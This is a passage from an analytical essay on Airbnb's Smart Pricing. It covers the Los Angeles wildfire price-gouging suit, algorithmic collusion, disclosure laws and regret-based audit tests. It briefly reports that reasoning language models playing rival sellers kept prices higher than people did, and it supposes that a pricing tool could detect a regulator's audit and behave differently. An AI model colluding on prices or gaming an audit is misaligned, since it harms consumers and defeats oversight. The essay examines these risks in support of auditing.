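The two sides disagree about who set those prices. The Los Angeles City Attorney (2026), in *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto’s Lawsuit Against Airbnb over Wildfire-Related Price Gouging*, says that Airbnb sets and advertises the price whenever Smart Pricing is on. Airbnb says that hosts set it. Its lawyer told the court in June 2026 that no case law requires the company to "police" prices that hosts set with an "optional" tool, as Varona (2026) reported in *Airbnb Seeks Toss Of Calif.'s Wildfire Price-Gouging Suit*. Both are partly right, because Airbnb picks the price within limits that the host enters. If the tool raised a price by 30%, the host had entered a maximum that allowed it, perhaps years earlier and with summer weekends in mind.

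That hearing concerned a demurrer, a request to dismiss a case on the grounds that the defendant broke no law even if all the alleged facts are true. Judge Robert Broadbelt refused the request, so the case continues, but he has not decided whether the allegations are true. According to Stempel's *Airbnb Must Face LA Lawsuit Alleging Price Gouging During 2025 Wildfires*, the judge held that even if hosts set the prices, the city has a case because it alleges that Airbnb advertised them and charged for the stays. The city could therefore win without proving that Smart Pricing raised any prices.

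In December 2026, Lane's *What Airbnb’s LA Fires Price Gouging Lawsuit Means for STR Investors* described the case as in discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's records. (Lane writes for a company that sells services to rental investors.) The city wants refunds for guests, a court order against further illegal rents, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 2,600 properties, the penalties could reach $6.5 million.

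### A price can be illegally high and still too low for the host

Whether a price breaches section 396 depends on how far it has risen since before the emergency, regardless of the host's best price. Suppose a disaster makes guests willing to pay 25% more for either of the two flats in the earlier example. The booking probability becomes 1 − p/250 + r/750, and prices change as follows.

| How the two prices come about | Before | After | Rise |
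|---|---|---|---|
| Tool maximises each listing's revenue separately | $120 | $150 | 25% |
| Each host maximises own profit, at a cost of $37 | $142 | $172 | 21% |
| Tool maximises total revenue | $150 | $187.50 | 25% |

All three break the 10% limit. A breach therefore gives no clue about what a tool maximises, or whether the host used one.

In the first row, the tool recommends $150, which is $18 above the legal maximum of $132 but $18.50 below the host's best price of $168.50 when the neighbour charges $150. The city could therefore be right that the recommendation is too high, and the hosts right that it is too low, for the same night.

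They could also be right about different hosts, dates or versions of the tool. Airbnb has announced new pricing tools since January 2025, so even a verdict against the company would concern an older version. When hosts complain that Smart Pricing stays at the top of their range, the cause may be a low maximum. If a host's best price is $138.50 and the maximum is $130, a tool that would otherwise charge $135 will charge $130 every night. The tool then looks as if it is pushing prices up, even though $130 is below the host's best price.

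### What the counts of price rises leave out

Better Neighbors LA, a coalition of housing activists and unions, used Inside Airbnb's scraped data to make its own count of listings whose prices rose by more than 10%. Capital & Main's *Did Some Airbnb Hosts Raise Rents Too High After L.A. Fires?* reports that the coalition found more than 1,450 in the city and more than 1,750 elsewhere in the county. One of the coalition's unions helps fund Capital & Main. Airbnb called the analysis inaccurate but did not provide its own figures.

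One host, who goes by Andy, told Capital & Main that he always used Smart Pricing. In the coalition's data, one of his listings, a guest suite in Pasadena, rose from $100 a night on 4 January to $149 on 17 January. At Airbnb's usual fees at the time, the extra $49 would have earned the company $8 to $10 per booked night. This suggests that the tool raised at least one price far past the limit. However, 17 January was the Friday before a public holiday, so the price might have risen somewhat anyway. Pasadena is a separate city from Los Angeles, so the suite is probably not among the properties in the lawsuit.

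A condo near Universal Studios went from $129 on 4 January to $169 on 17 January and $369 for the night of 5 February. Airbnb had reportedly disabled Smart Pricing by that date, so the tool is unlikely to explain the last increase. Thomas Bekker, who manages the condo, said that the increase had nothing to do with the fires and that Airbnb restricts changes to a "base rate" that the public can't see. If he set the price for 5 February in December, that night's price never rose. A proper count would compare the price of the same future night before and after 7 January.

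Lane dates the city's count of 2,600 listings to 3 March 2025, about six weeks after the switch-off. If those listings were still above the limit in March, either their hosts had chosen the prices or nobody had corrected the prices the tool had set. But 3 March may just be the day the city finished counting.

Prices also rose where Airbnb's tool had no role, evidently because many people raised them by hand. Grist cites a Washington Post analysis that found average rents in the Los Angeles area rose by 20% in the two weeks after the fire. *Public Report Re* (Los Angeles City Attorney, 2025) states that the office sent about 500 cease-and-desist letters to property owners and agents over reported rent increases.

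Wahi argues in *Illegal Price Gouging During LA Fires* that hosts were more likely than software to have made the sharpest increases, because pricing algorithms react gradually. Wahi, whose site belongs to PriceLabs, also cites the company's data showing that occupancy mostly did not spike in the affected neighbourhoods, where visitors' cancellations offset evacuees' bookings. But those neighbourhoods included Pacific Palisades and Altadena, which people were fleeing, so demand may have risen more elsewhere. If Smart Pricing still took searches into account, as it did in 2018, thousands of families searching at once could also have raised its prices before occupancy changed.

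### The switch-off as a natural experiment

Around 17 January, Airbnb disabled Smart Pricing for every user in two counties, whether or not they wanted to keep it. An investigator could compare how prices then changed for former users and for hosts in the same counties who had never used the tool, and make the same comparison in neighbouring Orange County, where the tool stayed on. Suppose that over the next fortnight prices fell by 8% for former users and 5% for the other hosts, while in Orange County users' and non-users' prices changed by the same percentage. The tool had then probably been keeping its users' prices about 3% higher.

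The switch-off could also help to identify which listings used the tool, which Hanazawa had to guess for Tokyo. A listing whose price changed every day until mid-January and then stayed the same was probably on Smart Pricing. Prices set by rival software would have kept changing. An investigator would need listing calendars scraped daily in January.

The effect of the switch-off is hard to isolate because Airbnb did several things at once. On 15 January, about two days before the switch-off, it announced that hosts in both counties would get an error message if they tried to raise prices by more than 10%, according to Skift's *Airbnb Cracks Down on Price Gouging During LA Fires* (2025). Skift also obtained an email in which Airbnb warned a host that it might roll prices back to their level before 7 January. Airbnb was also reminding hosts of the law, according to its page *The actions we’re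 taking on pricing in LA*, and the state's attorney general was promising prosecutions. If Smart Pricing users had raised prices most, the rollbacks would have affected them most, and their prices would have fallen even if Airbnb had left the tool on.

The 10% limit also makes the test lopsided. Once the tool was gone, hosts could cut their prices freely if it had been overpricing, but could raise them by no more than 10% if it had been underpricing. In the two-flat example before the fires, hosts whose price the tool had set at $120 would want to charge $142 without it, but Airbnb would stop them at $132. An investigator should therefore check whether former users bunched at exactly 10% above their old price more often than other hosts did. Such bunching would suggest the tool had been holding their prices down.

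The comparison also depends on which price replaced the tool's. If each listing went back to a price the host had entered years before, data from the first few days would reflect only how out of date that price was. Hosts who rely on automation may take weeks to notice the change.

A cleaner test may have become possible long after the evacuation, when the county let its price-gouging protections expire on 28 May 2026 but the city kept its own. If Airbnb restored Smart Pricing in the rest of the county before the city, an investigator could compare similar homes on either side of the city boundary. However, the 10% limit would still apply on the city side.

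### What Airbnb's records could show

Discovery could settle much of this without a natural experiment. Airbnb presumably logs when each price changed and whether the host or the tool changed it. With that log, the city could separate the 2,600 properties at issue into those where the tool raised the price past the limit and those where the host did. Other records might show the price limits each host entered, the prices recommended to hosts who never accepted them, and the objective in the tool's code. No outside study of Smart Pricing has had all of these records.

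The company's internal messages from 7 to 17 January could be just as useful. They might show when managers first noticed the rises, and whether anyone weighed the lost commission against the law before disabling the tool. Such messages would be evidence of intent. The ten-day delay alone proves little, since confusion during a disaster could equally explain it.

The city may not ask for all this, or may not get it. The judge's reasoning lets the city win on advertising and charging alone, so Airbnb could argue that what the tool maximises is irrelevant. Courts can also let one side inspect trade secrets while keeping them from the public. The case could settle before any evidence comes out at trial. The city's wildfire lawsuit against Blueground, a furnished-rental company, ended in a settlement with refunds, $1.2 million in penalties and a five-year injunction.

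Even complete records would not show whether hosts were better or worse off for using the tool, because Airbnb doesn't know their costs.

### Does a shared tool stop hosts from competing?

Los Angeles is suing Airbnb over price rises during an emergency, under a law that a single host acting alone could break. In The Sling, the economist Hal Singer makes the broader accusation that Smart Pricing helps hosts fix prices all year round.

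Singer argues that when rival hosts in the same area set prices independently, each keeps prices down for fear of being undercut. Once they hand their pricing to the same agent, that threat disappears. In his view, it makes no difference whether the agent is an algorithm or "a dude named Bob", or whether the rivals have shared confidential information. He adds that Airbnb pressures hosts to take part by telling them that a competitive price improves their search ranking, and he suggests that it might rank hosts lower for refusing the tool. He wants courts to treat the arrangement as illegal in itself, without requiring proof that Airbnb has market power.

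This describes the $150 tool in the two-flat example well. A host who expects a rival to follow the algorithm would earn more by undercutting the rival than by copying the algorithm's price, so Singer goes too far in claiming that copying is best. But the gain is only 21 cents a night, so few hosts would bother to leave the tool for it.

The argument fails if Airbnb uses the $120 tool, which makes hosts undercut each other, and Singer offers little evidence that it doesn't. He gives no example of Airbnb demoting a host who refused Smart Pricing, and advice that a competitive price improves ranking would normally push prices down. He says that proof of the tool raising prices would directly establish Airbnb's market power, but Zhang and colleagues found that adopters' prices fell by 5.7%. This result doesn't fully refute his claim, because two rivals can coordinate through the tool only if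 both use it, and fewer than 14% of hosts in the average zip code in the sample used it. Hanazawa's simulated price rise doesn't support Singer, because the simulation assumes the objective that he would have to prove.

The law is also against him for now. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court covering California, rejected a claim against hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The judges held that the hotels had chosen the software independently and that "obtaining information from the same source does not reduce the incentive to compete". They also reasoned that the software was not an input into producing hotel rooms, and treated the sharing of confidential information as what makes collusion possible.

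Singer replies that the market that matters is the sale of rooms, that the software is an input into those sales, and that the purpose of a common algorithm is to weaken competition. The American Antitrust Institute, which asked the court to rehear the case, argues that the judges confused proving that an agreement exists with proving that it harms competition.

The court's point about incentives is sound for a tool that only forecasts demand. If both hosts in the example buy the same accurate forecast and then price for themselves, they still settle at $142. They reach $150 only if a tool chooses both prices together. Smart Pricing also applies a price, based on booking records that rival hosts cannot see, although hosts can override it. An antitrust case against Airbnb would therefore depend heavily on what the tool maximises, which hosts would also need to know to check whether it underprices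 their homes.

### A laboratory experiment on pricing tools

The design of a tool can weaken competition even when sellers can ignore its advice. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) paired up 966 people online as rival sellers of an identical product. Each seller used a dashboard to build a pricing rule, such as "if the rival is cheaper, go one lower". The two rules then set prices between 2 and 10 for 50 periods, and the cheaper seller made the sale in each period. Each pair played five of these games, and the sellers could change their rules between games. The sellers had no costs, so each could expect to earn 1 per period if both charged 2, and 5 if both charged 10.

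The researchers varied only the help that the dashboard offered. A short message warning against price wars raised average prices. Prices rose most when the dashboard showed a message saying that both sellers would earn more with a rule that started at 10 and then followed the rival, along with a button to fill in that rule. A chatbot that gave neutral advice made no significant difference. Everyone could still build any rule they liked, so the higher prices came from persuasion and convenience alone. When the researchers had language models play each other instead, reasoning models kept prices even higher than people did.

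These results weaken the idea that an optional tool cannot reduce competition, and the one-click button is somewhat like the single tap that Airbnb introduced in autumn 2026. But the dashboard gave sellers explicit advice on how to avoid competing, whereas Airbnb stresses to hosts that they may lose bookings by charging too much. The researchers also distinguish the simple rules they tested from the predictive tools common in rentals, which estimate demand from large datasets. In the experiment, somebody always bought, however high the price, whereas in the two-flat example two-thirds of the guests put off by a higher price leave Airbnb altogether, which gives the company a reason to keep prices down.

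## Laws that require disclosure

Several laws in Europe and the United States now require platforms to disclose some information about prices, pay or rankings. These laws apply without a lawsuit, unlike discovery, which gives a company's records to one opponent in one case. A test of recommended prices needs the recommended price, the price charged, whether the night was booked, the host's costs, and some variation in price. No current law provides all of these for a tool like Smart Pricing.

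| Rule | Who informs whom | Does it cover recommended prices? | What an auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | Businesses inform consumers | No | A notice |
| EU Platform-to-Business Regulation | Marketplaces inform professional sellers | No, only search ranking | A description |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Very large platforms inform approved researchers | Possibly | Internal data, if the request succeeds |
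| EU Regulation 2024/1028 | Rental platforms inform public authorities | No | Nights sold, without prices |
| EU right of access to personal data | Companies inform individuals | Probably, for a host's own listing | One person's records |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Labour platforms inform workers | No, but it covers pay | Mostly explanations |
| New York City trip records | Ride-hailing companies inform the city, which informs the public | No, but they show fares and pay | Every trip |
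| Colorado's ride-hailing law | Companies inform drivers and passengers | No, but it covers fares and pay | One trip at a time |

### Rules that produce only a notice

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a challenge by a retailers' association. A business that uses an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The consumer doesn't learn which data the business used or what other people would pay. The act doesn't require any disclosure to hosts who receive price recommendations, because they are sellers rather than consumers. Guests wouldn't normally see the notice either if the tool uses only the season and the number of searches in the area.

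The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation has protected sellers since 2020. It requires marketplaces to state in their terms which main factors determine a listing's rank in search results, and why those factors matter more than others. A professional host can learn that price affects rank, but not how far a $20 cut would move a flat up the page. The regulation has no similar rule for recommended prices. Its rule on data is also weak. A platform must describe which data sellers can access, including data from their own sales, but it can comply by stating that they have no access.

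The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to repeal this regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. According to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*, the reason is that the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act have superseded it. This is only partly true for sellers' data, because the Digital Markets Act gives sellers a right to data about their own sales only on platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. The Commission designated Booking.com in 2024 but had not designated Airbnb by the end of 2025. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out the further difficulty that the Digital Markets Act borrows some of its definitions from the regulation.

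The proposal was still going through the legislature in November 2026. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had no position yet (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026), and both must agree before the law changes. Even if it does change, part of the regulation may survive, because a compromise text described in June kept some of its provisions (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026).

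### What researchers and authorities can obtain in Europe

Since October 2025, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act has let researchers request internal data from platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator first checks that the researchers belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. Booking.com has been on the Commission's list since 2023, but Airbnb was not on it at the end of 2025.

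The research must also concern a "systemic risk" such as discrimination or harm to consumers. A study of whether a tool costs hosts money might not qualify. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that recommended prices suit white hosts better than Black hosts, and a study of that difference would be more likely to qualify.

Airbnb does have to comply with Regulation 2024/1028, which has applied since 20 May 2026. In areas where hosts must register, rental platforms report each month how many nights each home was rented and how many guests stayed, along with its address and the listing's URL. The reports contain no prices, but they would solve a problem in the scraping studies, which is that public calendars show both booked and blocked nights as unavailable. In the earlier example, guests book a $120 flat on 60% of available nights and the host blocks a fifth of all nights, so the calendar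 shows it as unavailable 68% of the time. The report would show that guests rented it on 48% of all nights. Subtracting 48% from 68% gives the 20% of nights the host blocked, so the flat was available on 80% of nights, and dividing 48 by 80 gives the correct booking rate of 60%.

An authority could match these figures with prices scraped from the same web address. Outside researchers would find this much harder, because authorities may share the data with them only after removing anything that identifies the home or the host. Monthly totals also show little about a tool that changes prices every day.

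### A host's right to personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, may be the most useful for hosts. It gives individuals the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, including data the company generated. A host who rents out a home in their own name could ask Airbnb for every price it had recommended, with dates. Uber drivers in Britain used the British version of this right to obtain their trip records. Companies that own rental homes have no such right, and Airbnb might argue that a recommended price describes the home, not the host.

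The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a 2023 ruling in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to provide such information, along with specified personal data. Six Uber drivers had asked how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. The order covered how Uber used drivers' data to set pay.

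The EU's highest court explained in February 2025 what such information must contain. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check. The credit agency's explanation, however, implied that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value it had given each factor, and other people's scores from the surrounding months, so that she could check the explanation.

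The EU court instead required a company to explain, briefly and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data about them would have changed the result.

This could be very useful for a pricing tool, because a truthful explanation ought to include what the tool maximises, which is surely one of the principles behind its prices. Even an answer about how different data would have changed the price could reveal what the tool maximises. In the two-flat example, when the neighbour charges $6 more, a tool that maximises each listing's revenue raises its recommendation by $1, while a tool that maximises total revenue raises it by $2. But the neighbour's price is not the host's personal data, so the host may have no right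 to that answer.

Hosts would also struggle to show that the duty applies to them. It covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect the person. Uber's control over pay fits this description better than Airbnb's optional Smart Pricing tool does. Hosts can override the tool, so Airbnb could argue that they make the decision.

The Digital Omnibus could also make access requests harder. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed changes to four past cases, including those against Uber and Ola, and found that companies could more easily refuse people seeking evidence for an employment dispute. They might also refuse a host seeking evidence of underpricing. The Council of the EU was more cautious in its June text. It added criteria for judging when requests are excessive, but its presidency opposed letting companies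 refuse merely because they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was abusive.

### Disclosure to drivers and the public

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives drivers and couriers more rights than the GDPR does. Platforms must tell them the main factors behind automated decisions about their earnings, including the price of individual jobs. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing these systems, and large platforms must pay for an expert to assist the representatives. The directive doesn't cover Airbnb hosts, because it excludes services that mainly help people share assets such as homes.

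Most drivers don't have these rights yet either. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported the day before the deadline that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Until their governments write the directive into national law, drivers generally cannot rely on it against a private company.

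New York City's approach produces much better data. Uber and Lyft report every trip to the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, which publishes the records online. Each record includes the pick-up and drop-off zones, times, distance, passenger fare and driver's pay, so anyone can calculate the company's share. For example, if the passenger's base fare is $25 and the driver receives $19, the company keeps 24%. Tolls, taxes and tips are recorded separately, so researchers don't have to guess which payments belong to the company, as they did with the FairFare records.

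The city's files also don't depend on volunteers, so they include satisfied and dissatisfied drivers alike. But they don't identify drivers, so nobody can follow one person's earnings over time. They also omit the offers that drivers refused. New York sets minimum pay for drivers, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

Colorado's law, which the union behind FairFare campaigned for, requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers what the passenger paid and passengers what the driver received. British drivers lost this information when Uber changed their statements. The data is usable, but drivers receive it one receipt at a time and have to pool their receipts before anyone can find a pattern.

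### A statistical test for collusion

A law that gave an auditor a platform's complete logs would allow a much more direct test. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) designed such a test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, but for the opposite suspicion, that pricing algorithms learn to keep prices too high. They reason that a competing seller will charge close to the most profitable price, given what everyone else does, so a seller who keeps passing up easy profits may be colluding.

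They call the missed profit regret. This differs from Airbnb's booking regret, which compares a suggestion with the price a guest paid. Suppose a seller with a cost of c charges pₜ on night t, and xₜ(p) is the probability of a sale that night at any price p. The auditor considers a rule, σ, that replaces some prices with others, such as "whenever the price was $150, charge $143.50". Over T nights, the average profit the seller missed by not following that rule is

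(1/T) × Σ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)].

Calibrated regret is this amount for whichever rule would have earned the most.

Colluding sellers could pass a simpler test that compares a seller's profit with what a single fixed price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers, whose costs are 10 and 20 cents, and buyers who value each product at up to $1. Competing sellers would charge about 50 and 55 cents. Suppose instead that both charge 66 cents, but the lower-cost seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 50 cents or less and charges them 30. No single price would earn that seller more, because the 30-cent sales add profit. But the seller would earn more by lowering the 66-cent price to 60 and keeping the 30-cent price, so calibrated regret reveals the collusion.

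The auditor cannot observe what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge, so the algorithm must choose prices at random, with known probabilities, at least occasionally. The log records these probabilities, the price chosen and the resulting sales. If the algorithm charges $138 on one night in ten, the auditor counts each booking at that price as ten. On average, this gives the number of bookings the flat would have had at $138 every night.

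The auditor doesn't need to know the seller's exact cost. The test calculates the regret for every cost in a plausible range, takes the lowest, and adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target the regulator sets.

Keeping the margin of error small takes a lot of data. If a flat charges $120 on half its nights and $138 on the others, Hartline and colleagues' formula requires about seven million nights for a margin of $1 a night at 95% confidence. With ten equally likely prices of up to $200, it requires about eight billion nights. It requires so many because its guarantee holds even if demand changes unpredictably from night to night. The earlier comparison of $120 and $138 needed only about 23,000 nights, but it assumed identical flats and steady demand. A panel of hosts could never collect seven million nights, but a platform with a million listings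 on its tool could do so in a week.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removed the requirement that the seller try every price. For a price the seller never charged, the test assumes the highest missed profit that the data allow. Suppose a flat sells on 60% of nights at $120 and a booked night costs the host $37. A higher price shouldn't attract more guests, so at $130 the flat would sell on at most 60% of nights, and the host has missed at most $6 a night by not charging it. The seller passes only if regret is low even under these pessimistic assumptions. When the seller's exact probabilities of charging each price are unavailable, the auditor can sometimes estimate them from how often each price appeared over a short period.

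They also found that colluding algorithms can pass if the auditor allows for costs that are too high. With the two flats priced at $150, for example, the test finds a little regret if a night costs the host $37, but none if the auditor considers a cost of $50 plausible.

### Testing whether sellers would have earned more

An auditor could use the same calculation to look for underpricing, by measuring how much hosts would have gained from charging a price other than the recommended one. Replacing the host's profit in the formula with the listing's revenue, or with the platform's total revenue, would also help show what the tool maximises. Hartline and colleagues don't propose this extension, but the two-flat example shows how it would work. The table gives the most that could be gained per night by changing one flat's price while keeping the other's the same.

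| What the auditor measures | Tool recommends $120 for both | Tool recommends $150 for both |
|---|---|---|
| The listing's revenue | Nothing | $3.13, by charging $125 |
| The host's profit, at a cost of $37 | $1.71, by charging $138.50 | $0.21, by charging $143.50 |
| Total revenue from both flats | $2.00, by charging $140 | Nothing |

Each tool has zero regret on the quantity it maximises, meaning that no other price would increase that quantity. If an auditor found no regret for total revenue but $3.13 of regret for the listing's own revenue, that would be good evidence that the platform was setting prices for its own benefit. Measuring regret for total revenue also requires data on bookings at neighbouring flats, which only the platform has.

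An auditor can also compare hosts' real costs with the cost at which a host's regret is lowest. Recommendations of $120 suit a host with no costs, and recommendations of $150 suit a host with a cost of $50. If interviews put hosts' real costs at about $37, recommendations of $120 would suggest that the tool ignores costs, and recommendations of $150 would suggest that it keeps neighbours from competing. Hartline and colleagues note that platforms such as Airbnb could ask sellers to report their costs to the tool, and that a regulator could then require prices that are competitive for those costs. This would protect guests from inflated prices. An auditor could use the same reports to check whether the prices were too low for hosts.

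The auditor would have to choose the replacement rules carefully. The earlier tool, for example, cut both Tuesday's and Saturday's price to $94, when only the Tuesday cut made sense. A rule that reversed both cuts would lower revenue, so the test would miss the mistake. Only a rule that reversed just the Saturday cut would reveal it. The log must therefore include whatever might justify different prices, such as the day of the week and local events.

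Airbnb's own pricing experiments could supply the random variation in price that the test needs. Hosts' overrides are less suitable, because hosts often override the tool when they know something about demand.

### Trade secrets, gaming and privacy

Platforms can reasonably object to publishing such logs, because a competitor like PriceLabs could train an imitation of Airbnb's tool on millions of recommended prices without seeing the code. The objection is much weaker if the logs are shown only to a regulator in confidence. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU court held that a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court handling the access request, which then decides how much whoever made it may see. The court also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exception like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade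 secret.

Testing a tool's logs also reduces the need to see its code. Hartline and colleagues argue that inspecting code is expensive, may leak intellectual property, and reveals little about how a neural network will behave. But inspection is more useful than they suggest for learning what a tool maximises. The loss function in Airbnb's 2018 system fits on one line, and a regulator who saw the equivalent line for the 2026 tool would learn a great deal without the rest of the code.

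A platform may also fear that sellers will manipulate a tool they understand. If hosts knew that scarcity raised recommended prices, a group of them might block nights at the same time to push prices up. Because search rankings carry a similar risk, the Platform-to-Business Regulation lets platforms withhold details about them that would enable manipulation at consumers' expense. This risk doesn't justify hiding what the pricing tool maximises, however, because a host who learns that the tool ignores costs can choose a better price but can't use that knowledge to manipulate the tool.

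Platforms might manipulate the audit too. Hartline and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A pricing tool could likewise behave well on a regulator's test cases and differently with real guests. Logs from normal operation avoid this problem if they are genuine, which an auditor could check by comparing them with recommendations that hosts saved themselves.

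Privacy is the hardest objection to answer if the data are to be public. In 2014, New York released taxi records in which it had disguised the licence numbers so poorly that a software developer recovered them within hours. Removing the numbers works reasonably well for taxis but would not work for homes, because anybody could match a published series of nightly prices with a public listing and calculate the host's income. Auditors don't need guests' names. They could analyse the logs on a secure system and publish only averages, as the Digital Services Act already allows approved researchers to do. Others who wanted to check the results would have to apply for the same access.
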